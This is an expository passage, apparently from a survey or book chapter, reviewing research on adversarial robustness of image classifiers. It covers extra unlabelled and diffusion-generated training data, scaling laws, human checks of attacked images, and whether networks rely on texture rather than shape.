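Labelling photographs by hand takes more work than collecting them, but a network can learn most of what robustness requires without labels. A robust classifier has to give the right class for an unaltered photograph and keep giving it when an attacker changes the photograph slightly. The network needs labels to learn the right class, but it can learn to keep its answer the same under slight changes without knowing what the photograph shows.

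Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, whose loss has a separate part for each requirement:

$$L_{\text{standard}}(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second part, *p* is the network's list of class probabilities and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much two such lists differ. This part is large when an attack within the budget can shift the probabilities a lot, and it doesn't use the correct label *y*. *β* sets the weight of the second part.

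The extra photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection that includes CIFAR-10 as a hand-labelled subset. Most of the collection shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a network to recognise those classes plus "none of these". They kept the 50,000 best matches for each class and left out anything too close to a test photograph. They then used a network with standard training on CIFAR-10 to predict labels for these 500,000 images, and adversarially trained a second network on all the images.

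The second network classified 62.5% of test photographs correctly under the strongest attack Carmon and colleagues tried with changes of up to 8/255. An earlier TRADES network, trained on only the 50,000 labelled photographs, classified 55.4% correctly. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%.

Images with guessed labels helped almost as much as images with true ones. On SVHN, the house-number collection, adversarial training on the core set of 73,000 images gave 75.3% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with their labels removed raised this to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% when the same images kept their true labels. On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 labels plus the unlabelled photographs beat adversarial training with all 50,000 labels and no extra photographs.

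Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, using only CIFAR-10 images. They kept the labels of 10,000 training images and hid the labels of the other 40,000.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 labelled | 73.8% | 37.5% | 50.8% |
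| 10,000 labelled, 40,000 unlabelled | 73.4% | 42.5% | 57.9% |
| 50,000 labelled | 85.4% | 50.0% | 58.5% |

The last column counts only test photographs that the network classified correctly before the attack. By that measure, the unlabelled images helped nearly as much as labelled ones. The network trained with unlabelled images still scored lower overall, but only because it classified fewer photographs correctly before the attack.

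Both teams also proved that in the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues, the extra examples needed for robustness don't have to be labelled. A learner can use many unlabelled points to find the line through the two class means, and Zhai and colleagues show that a single labelled point is then enough to tell which end belongs to which class.

In Carmon and colleagues' tests, 100,000 extra images brought about half the gain of 500,000, though they warn that tuning problems make the trend less clear. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a gain of 1.83 points from going from 200,000 extra images to 500,000. One reason for the modest return is that images further down the ranking are less likely to belong to any of the ten classes. The extra images do have to show roughly the right things. Mixing in irrelevant pictures weakened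 the benefit, though a set that was half random images still helped noticeably. Altering the existing photographs was no substitute for adding new ones, as two popular methods, blanking out patches and combining transformations such as rotation and colour shifts, improved clean accuracy but left robustness essentially unchanged.

### Fifty million generated images

Tiny Images contains a limited number of cats and trucks, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step from a random pattern. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Gowal and colleagues reached 66.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2021, using 100 million generated images. Wang's team used a newer diffusion model and reached 70.7% with half as many images. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 88.7%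 to 93.3%. Both accuracies under attack were measured with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attacks used in 2019.

To isolate the effect of quantity, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network repeatedly, each time with a different number of generated images. They held the training time fixed, so every run processed the same total number of images, but runs with larger collections repeated each image fewer times.

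| Generated images added | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, accuracy under attack on new photographs peaked less than a quarter of the way through training, then fell nine points. Accuracy on the training photographs kept rising until it was almost 60 points higher. Half a million generated images completely removed this overfitting, which Schmidt and colleagues had set out to explain.

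The first 500,000 images added about 2.4 points per doubling of the training set, and the next 49.5 million added about 0.3. Part of this drop comes from the fixed training time, since each run processed only 20 million images and could not have used 50 million different ones. The same network reached 67.3% with 20 million generated images and six times as much training. The larger network that reached 70.7% also trained for longer. More images therefore keep helping for a while, as long as the network and training time grow too.

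The quality of the generated images mattered a great deal. Researchers measure it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. Wang and colleagues lowered the quality by cutting the generator's steps from 20 to 5, which raised the FID from 1.8 to 35.5. A classifier trained on a million of these images was 57.8% accurate under attack, less accurate than one trained on 100,000 better images.

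The generator had learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training photographs, so its 50 million images contained no new information about cats or trucks. They still took the small network from 54% to 67%. Reprocessing the photographs could not have helped if they held too little information for robustness, as in the Gaussian theorem. They must therefore have held considerably more information about robust classification than adversarial training could extract from them directly. A diffusion model presumably helps because its design suits photographs, so it fills the space between them with plausible new ones. If so, built-in knowledge has again replaced data, as thresholding did for black-and-white digits.

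New information also helps, sometimes much more than extra images generated from the original photographs alone. On TinyImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, a network reached 21.6% without generated images. Adding images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%, while using a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. So CIFAR-10 may be unusual in how much a generator trained only on the original photographs can help.

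### A formula for robustness

To estimate how far training on more images could help, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data. In more than 230 training runs, they trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, at seven levels of quality. A network usually saw each image only once.

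The main version of the law has three terms:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

*L* is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training images. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images, and it is higher when image quality is lower. For hypothetical synthetic images with an FID of zero, *A* is 6.69, *B* is 9.89 and *E* is 0.48.

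Because the exponents are so small, halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images, and halving the size term takes a network about 18 times as large. The best policy is to increase the number of images and the network size at roughly the same rate. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' record network was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more images, and it scored almost a point higher.

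Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different synthetic images, with some real photographs mixed in. It reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and another network reached 71.7% without training on any real photographs. The table compares the 2024 record with earlier results at the same perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
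|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 87.3% | 45.8% (PGD) |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 62.5% (PGD) |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% (AutoAttack) |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% (AutoAttack) |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% (AutoAttack) |

These figures are historical, and the rise isn't all due to data, because networks also grew and training methods improved over the same years.

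The formula also roughly explains the 26 points that the 2024 network still lacked. Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy falls by about 0.75 points for every 0.01 increase in loss. At that rate, their fitted numbers imply that about 6 points are due to having too few images, 4 to the network's limited size and 6 to the imperfect quality of the synthetic images. The remaining 10 come from *E*, and no amount of scaling would recover them.

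The predicted ceiling is therefore about 90%, or about 84% with the generators available in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues also put the human level at about 90%, and they estimate that reaching it would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time would need about 3,000 years to do that many. Their best network took a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

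An extrapolation across almost nine powers of ten deserves some suspicion. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula to the same kind of training runs, and it gives a ceiling closer to 87%. Both formulas also assume one family of convolutional networks and one way of training them, and a better method could change every constant. But the near-term prediction held up well. The formulas were used to choose network and data sizes nobody had tried, and the resulting networks beat the previous record.

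### When the horse turns into a dog

A ceiling at 90% is puzzling, because an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many perfect images should make very few mistakes if every attacked image still shows what its label says. To check whether the attacked images still matched their labels, three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's best network, first in the attacked version and then in the original. They had no time limit and rated their confidence in each answer.

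People classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, about 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals. One attacked horse looked like a dog to them. If they had also correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

About 3 of the missing 9.5 points have nothing to do with the attack, because the three people also misread roughly one in ten of the original images in this group, which are tiny and often hard to make out. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge. They counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four judges named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the full test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of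 the people chose the same wrong class. The others no longer showed any clear object.

A score of 100% is therefore not a fair target. The usual limit of 8/255 is meant to preserve each image's true class, but attacks on this network apparently change the class of about one CIFAR-10 image in fourteen. A classifier that saw as people do would be marked wrong for labeling those images correctly. A plateau near 90% would then reflect a flaw in the test, not an inability of networks to learn to see as people do.

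The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human figure comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the project. They also saw perturbations designed to fool a network, rather than the ones that would mislead them most, so their 90.5% does not measure robust accuracy as the network's 73.7% does. The number of invalid images also depends on which network the attack targets, since fooling a highly robust network takes a more substantial change than fooling an ordinary one.

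Invalid images also explain only part of the network's failures. With all 727 removed, Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the most robust of 2024, scores 79.5%, while their estimate for people rises to 96.5%. The network still misclassifies more than 1,900 images that people can recognize.

### Billions of photographs without adversarial training

All the networks discussed so far were trained on adversarially perturbed images from CIFAR-10's ten classes. Many widely used vision models have had no adversarial training but have learned from thousands of times as many photographs. If training on more images is enough to make a classifier robust, these models should be at least somewhat robust.

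Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 such models, whose training sets ranged from the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet to 22 billion images from the web. They changed ImageNet photographs in six ways, including shifted colours, semi-transparent geometric patterns, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renditions. For each model they calculated the attack success rate, which is the share of images it classified correctly before the change that it got wrong afterwards.

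People can see these changes, and Zimmerli and colleagues did not limit their size or use the models' gradients to find the worst ones. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about imperceptible perturbations, and the researchers call for gradient-based attacks to test whether the trends hold.

Considered separately, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with one 13.4 points lower. But developers tend to train larger models on more data, and the correlation between the two was 0.59 across these 36 models. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the drop associated with a tenfold increase was 12.5 points for model size and only 0.5 for data. At that rate, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the success rate by about 2 points.

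The most robust of the 36 models was the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images and had a success rate of 10.3%. A version of SigLIP 2 with almost exactly as many weights did nearly as well after learning from about 155 times as many images. Many of the CLIP models, which learn by matching web images to their captions, did worse than the size of their training sets would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality of the captions and images is the reason. But when two CLIP models shared an architecture, the one with more training data was almost always more robust.

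The models also differ in their training task. The average success rate was 34.3% for models trained on class labels, 28.4% for models that learned from images alone, and 27.9% for models that matched images with text. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the choice of task matters little. The comparison can't settle this, because the text-matching models also had far more data, and nobody trained the same network on the same images in all three ways.

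There is one small measurement of a web-scale model under imperceptible or nearly imperceptible changes. GPT-4, the fourth judge in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, correctly classified 44% of the 2,629 attacked images, 20 percentage points below people. The perturbations were designed against a different network, so GPT-4 would probably score lower if attacked directly. The team didn't test GPT-4 on the original images, so it's unclear how many of its errors the attack caused.

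### The same images under different training

A cleaner comparison uses the same images and changes only the training method. Carmon and colleagues also gave a network standard training on their enlarged collection of 550,000 photographs. This network classified 96.4% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 89.7% for their robust network, but its accuracy fell to 0% under attack.

Training against a weak attack is not enough. Zhai and colleagues trained a network on their 10,000 labelled and 40,000 unlabelled images with a single attack step instead of seven. Its clean accuracy rose to 78.6%, but its accuracy under the seven-step attack was 2.3%, compared with 42.5% for the network trained with seven steps. In both experiments the images were the same, and the training objective determined whether the network had any real resistance to attack, with the quantity and quality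 of the images then determining how much.

A result of zero at 8/255 could hide a small improvement, because the extra photographs might have slightly increased the size of the change needed to fool the standard network. Half a million photographs may also be too few to show what billions would do. But if attacks exploited only random gaps left by a small sample, eleven times as many photographs should have closed at least some of them, and there is no sign of that at 8/255. A shortage of images does not explain why a network with standard training is so easy to fool. To explain that, one has to look at what such a network uses to recognise an object.

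## Do classifiers recognise objects by texture rather than shape?

For years, researchers thought that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognised objects by shape, with the first layers responding to edges, later layers combining edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combining the parts into a car. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether CNNs instead rely mainly on textures such as fur or skin. A cat in an ordinary photograph has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so recognising it doesn't show which of the two a network uses. The researchers therefore made pictures whose outline and texture came from different classes.

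### A cat with elephant skin

They started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures, all from 16 everyday classes such as cat, bottle and truck. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while the textures for manufactured things showed many of the same object together, such as rows of bottles.

Geirhos and colleagues then used a technique called style transfer to combine an object from one photograph with the texture of another. The technique adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network's responses to it resemble, position by position, its responses to the object photograph. It also makes certain averages of the responses match those for the texture photograph. These averages measure how strongly pairs of responses occur together across the whole picture. Because they leave out position, they carry over the surface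 without its layout. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class. The two classes were the same in 80 images and conflicted in the other 1,200.

Ten people saw each image for about a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions said there was no right answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images, and their 1,000 classes were grouped into the same 16 categories. All four had correctly classified every source photograph, so each network could recognise the object and the texture separately.

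The test counts the answers that match the shape and the answers that match the texture, and ignores the rest:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the test on their own ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. Out of every 1,000 images, it classified 117 by shape, 484 by texture and 399 as something else. Its shape bias was 117 / (117 + 484), or 19.5%.

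In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The convolutional networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for an image of a tabby cat with elephant skin, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. When Geirhos and colleagues asked a second group of people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, the group still showed a substantial shape bias. A network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, had a texture bias similar to that of the networks trained on ImageNet.

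### Repainting ImageNet

The networks may rely on texture because ImageNet never requires them to use anything else. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet, using a fast style-transfer program to give each ImageNet picture the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The brushwork and colour in the new pictures are unrelated to the class, but the main outlines mostly survive.

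A standard ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five answers for 92.9% of ordinary test photographs but only 16.4% of repainted ones. After training on repainted pictures, a network of the same design scored 79.0% on new repainted pictures and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, so the network's design had not prevented it from using shape.

The 82.6% is less impressive than it looks because the network started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet. The rise in shape bias could also be partly an artefact. The training and test images were both made with style transfer, so the network might have learned to discount the traces it leaves. Geirhos and colleagues used different style-transfer methods for training and testing to make this less likely. They also ran a test without style transfer, filling the silhouette of one object with a photographed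 texture from another class. The network trained on repainted pictures still classified these images by shape more often than the ordinary network did.

It was also more accurate than the ordinary network on images with noise, low contrast and most other distortions, though less accurate on blurred images. None of these distortions was chosen to fool the network, so the results don't show whether a higher shape bias helps against perturbations that are.

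### Recognising objects from small patches

A network can do well on ImageNet without relating distant parts of a picture to one another. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such a network, called BagNet. It is a ResNet-50 with many of its filters shrunk to a single pixel, so that each of its final features depends on only a small square patch of the image. For each patch, BagNet computes a score for every class. It then averages the scores over all patches and picks the class with the highest average, so the positions of the patches do not affect the result.

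BagNet had the right class among its top five answers for 87.6% of test photographs when it used patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the picture's area. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5%, which made it about as accurate as AlexNet. Its highest-scoring patches show that it often recognised the tench, a fish, from human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up a tench to be photographed.

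BagNet shows that small patches are enough for high accuracy, but an ordinary network might still use more. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested ordinary networks for similar behaviour. When they scrambled the layout of pictures but kept the local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. When they masked several separate parts of a picture at once, the effect on VGG-16's class scores was close to the sum of the effects of masking each part alone, as it would be in BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from this pattern, so they evidently combine distant parts to some extent. The scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets, so VGG-16 is the only network with the scrambling result.

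A patch 33 pixels wide can contain small shapes, such as an eye, a beak or the edge of a wheel. BagNet's success is therefore evidence that local information is sufficient, but not necessarily that texture alone is. On Stylized-ImageNet, where texture is useless, Geirhos and colleagues found that a BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy, while one with 33-pixel patches reached 48.9%. The larger patches must therefore provide some information about the shape of small parts.

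### How training sets the balance

Hermann and colleagues tested whether texture is easier than shape for convolutional networks to learn. They trained networks from scratch on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples.

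That makes ordinary ImageNet training the more likely cause, and one standard part of it, random cropping, turned out to matter. Developers train on random crops to get more variety from each photograph, and a crop can be as small as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a dog often contains fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped the centre of each picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then went back to random crops and added other changes to the training photographs, one at a time.

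| ResNet-50 training, with changes added in turn | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Random noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| No crop smaller than 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

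The final network classified most conflicting images by shape, even though it had never trained on a repainted picture. It lost 5.5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, which suggests that fine surface detail helps with ImageNet. For example, ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, some of which have similar outlines.

The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 that first learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a matching one trained on class labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar responses to differently altered copies of one photograph, reached 37.0%. But ordinary training on class labels reached 40.4% when Hermann and colleagues altered the photographs in the same way, so SimCLR's gain seems to come from the alterations rather than the objective.

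Hermann and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the shape class of each conflicting image from the internal responses of networks that mostly answered by texture. It was right 66.2% of the time for ResNet-50 and 77.9% for AlexNet, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet, shape was easier to identify this way than texture. Both networks thus contained much information about shape that hardly affected their answers.

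### Larger and newer models

Since about 2020, vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many uses. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and updates its description of each patch using the descriptions of all the others, in a step called attention. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained one with 22 billion weights and reported that its shape and texture bias matched that of humans more closely than any earlier model's.

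*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested systems that join an image network to a language model and respond to written prompts about pictures. Whether these systems leaned towards shape or texture depended on the image network, but the language model and the wording of the prompt also played a crucial role. In some systems, changing the wording could shift the balance without any retraining, so their shape or texture score can't be a fixed property of how they process images.

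*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard vision networks lean towards texture, using a new set of images made from TinyImageNet whose shape and texture conflict. The networks shift markedly towards shape when training includes guidance from language. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), models trained to generate images lean much further towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do. The balance between shape and texture also varies greatly between object classes.

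So the low scores of 2018 are specific to one generation of networks and one way of training them. Several recent studies also dispute that, even for those networks, the test measures reliance on texture.

### Preferring a cue and depending on it

The conflict test measures which cue a classifier prefers. To measure how much the classifier depends on a cue, one has to remove that cue and see how much accuracy falls. Suppose a classifier recognises cats equally well by outline and by fur but gives fur slightly more weight. It picks the class of the fur whenever the two conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. But it does not depend on texture, because it could still recognise a cat by its outline if the fur pattern were removed from an ordinary photograph.

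Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, after listing several faults in the conflict test. The transferred textures contain colour and pieces of outline as well as texture. They also fill the background, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole picture gets more evidence for the texture class than the shape class. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

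There is good evidence that the background affects how strongly classifiers favour texture over shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on images with conflicting shape and texture, after removing the texture outside the object (*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*). Shape bias rose consistently, and for ordinary networks the rise was about as large as the gain from training on repainted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias with their filled silhouettes.

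Burgert and colleagues used 800 ordinary photographs from 16 classes and weakened one cue at a time. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares to break up the overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to break up the shapes of parts as well. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but keeps strong edges fairly sharp, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part, choosing from written class names instead of icons, and no one saw more than one version of the same photograph. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

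| | Overall shape broken up | Shapes of parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

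The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but only 28% when the shapes of parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the 28% figure without changing the architecture. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' view that training matters a great deal. CLIP, which was trained with captions, had the results closest to people's.

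The comparison between 80% and 28% is not clear-cut, because the two alterations are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues' measurements show that the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A filter that removed four-fifths of the texture might have lowered accuracy far more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which could themselves mislead a network. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the leftover texture and the artificial edges. When they weakened two cues at once, accuracy was higher when only shape remained than when only texture did, although the same difference in strength may affect that result.

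The comparison with people supports part of the original claim. A standard ResNet-50 depends on texture much more than people do, although it may not depend on texture more than on local shape. People lost about 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while the network lost about 20%, ten times as much. When the shapes of parts were broken up, people lost 24% and the network lost 72%, three times as much.

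These results fit the BagNet evidence better than the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper suggests. On a 224-pixel picture, the squares of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. A randomly placed 33-pixel patch has less than a one in fifty chance of lying entirely inside one square. The shuffle would therefore cut through nearly every patch that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches uses, so a network that relies on small patches should lose a lot of accuracy. Both studies are consistent with a network that relies on local detail, including both texture and the shape of small parts.

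### Can people recognise the textures?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people can identify the two classes in the conflicting images. They asked 88 people to name the shape class in some images and the texture class in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. On the original images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. On REFINED-BIAS, their new set of images, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.79 for texture.

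This casts doubt on the human score of 95.9%. A person who can't tell whether a surface comes from a clock or a chair has little choice but to answer by shape. Geirhos and colleagues' participants recognised almost all the original texture photographs, so the textures seem to become hard to recognise when style transfer applies them to another object. These images are therefore not a fair test of how strongly people prefer shape, though people may well prefer it even when both cues are clear.

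Kim and colleagues also object to the formula. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise simply because a network has become worse at recognising textures. The score also depends on which answers the test allows. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from their full list of classes, the networks named the shape in 4% of the original images and the texture in 21%. With answers limited to a preselected set, the figures were 20% and 30%. The formula gives a shape bias of 16% for the first pair of averages and 40% for the second.

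REFINED-BIAS separately measures how well a network recognises objects by shape and by texture. It contains 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten of the classes, such as clock and hourglass, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, by texture. For each image, a network scores 1 point if the correct class comes first in its full ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is the average on the rest.

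Kim and colleagues measured a texture preference of 0.77 for a standard ResNet-50 on the original images. On REFINED-BIAS, where preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivities, it was 0.49, almost even. The two tests also gave different results for large models. Only one of three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, had a shape preference that differed significantly from an even split on the original images, while all three did on REFINED-BIAS.

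The new test also has weaknesses. It no longer puts shape and texture in conflict, and it measures them on different kinds of object. A network that recognises clocks by shape and strawberries by texture would get a balanced score, but we would learn little from that about how it recognises a cat, which has both a distinctive outline and distinctive fur. Kim and colleagues also judge their test partly by whether it gives the results they expect. For instance, they assume that adversarial training should not affect shape preference, so they treat the large effect found with the original test as a flaw in that test, though the effect might be real. Their criticism of the original images doesn't depend on this assumption, however, and the low agreement on texture is hard to dismiss.

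### Two animals from the same pieces

Breaking up a picture shows how much a network depends on shape, but it also makes the image unnatural. To change the overall shape while keeping both pictures intact, Doshi and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. At each step of removing noise, the model worked on both arrangements, and the program combined the two corrections. A network that only counts local patterns can barely tell the two arrangements apart, because they contain the same pieces.

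The test has 72 such pairs, covering nine kinds of animal. A network gets a pair right only if it names both animals, so random guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs. Doshi and colleagues call the share of pairs a network gets right its configural shape score. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so a network is unlikely to succeed by examining the small areas where two pieces meet.

A standard ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right (16.7%). A vision transformer trained on class labels got 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned from images and text, got 77.8%, even though the two transformers had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). The best models came close to the human level, and most of them had learned either from images and text or, like DINOv2, from images without class labels.

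Doshi and colleagues traced this ability in DINOv2 to information passing between distant parts of the picture. The configural shape score dropped sharply when they restricted attention in a middle layer so that each patch received information only from patches one or two steps away. It hardly changed when they blocked those nearby patches and left the distant ones.

Training on repainted pictures, adversarial training, and training that forces each layer to use only its strongest responses all raised shape bias considerably, but they raised the configural shape score little or not at all. Across all 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so one accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

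A diffusion model generated the test images, which are paintings of a few animals, so the exact scores may not carry over to photographs. The two measures still differ enough to change the interpretation of the Stylized-ImageNet experiment. Training on repainted pictures made texture less useful for classification and raised the network's shape bias to 81%, but it did not make networks much better at recognising how the parts of an object fit together. If a network trained this way resists attack no better than an ordinary one, that would be evidence against texture as the cause, but it would not show how a network that recognises whole shapes as people do would respond.

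## Does reliance on texture or fine detail explain imperceptible attacks?

Researchers often attribute adversarial examples directly to reliance on texture. For example, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) write in *The Shape of Events* that networks use fine texture as a key cue and that this makes them vulnerable to attack. That statement combines three claims. The first is that classifiers go by texture when it conflicts with shape, which was true of the standard networks of 2018, although researchers dispute how to measure it. The second is that classifiers use fine detail that people barely notice. The third is that this reliance on texture or fine detail explains why imperceptible changes fool classifiers. Neither of the first two claims implies the third.

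Texture and fine detail also differ. The patches on a giraffe are a coarse texture, while the sharp edge of a cup is fine detail that belongs to its shape.

### Broad forms and fine detail

Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a bright left half and a dark right half make up one cycle. Ten evenly spaced zebra stripes make ten cycles. Hairs that alternate between light and dark from one pixel to the next make 112 cycles, the most such a picture can hold. A calculation called the Fourier transform splits any image into waves of different frequencies and directions. Adding the waves together restores the image, so researchers can remove or alter some of them and test how a network classifies the result.

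Most of the variation in natural photographs is at low frequencies. A wave's power (its strength squared) usually falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power (Jo and Bengio, 2017, *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*).

This makes fine detail a plausible weak point. If an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the perturbation has a variance of about 0.001, which is less than 2% of the pixel values' variance of about 0.06. That is far too little to disturb the broad forms. But the faint directions from which Prach and Lampert's network got 85% accuracy also hold only about 2% of the variance, so the perturbation is almost large enough to erase them.

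*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes image frequency from response frequency, which measures how quickly the output changes as the input changes. An adversarial example always involves a quick change in the classifier's output, but the change in the image could be high-frequency, such as a fine grain, or low-frequency, such as a broad, faint shading.

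### Networks and filtered photographs

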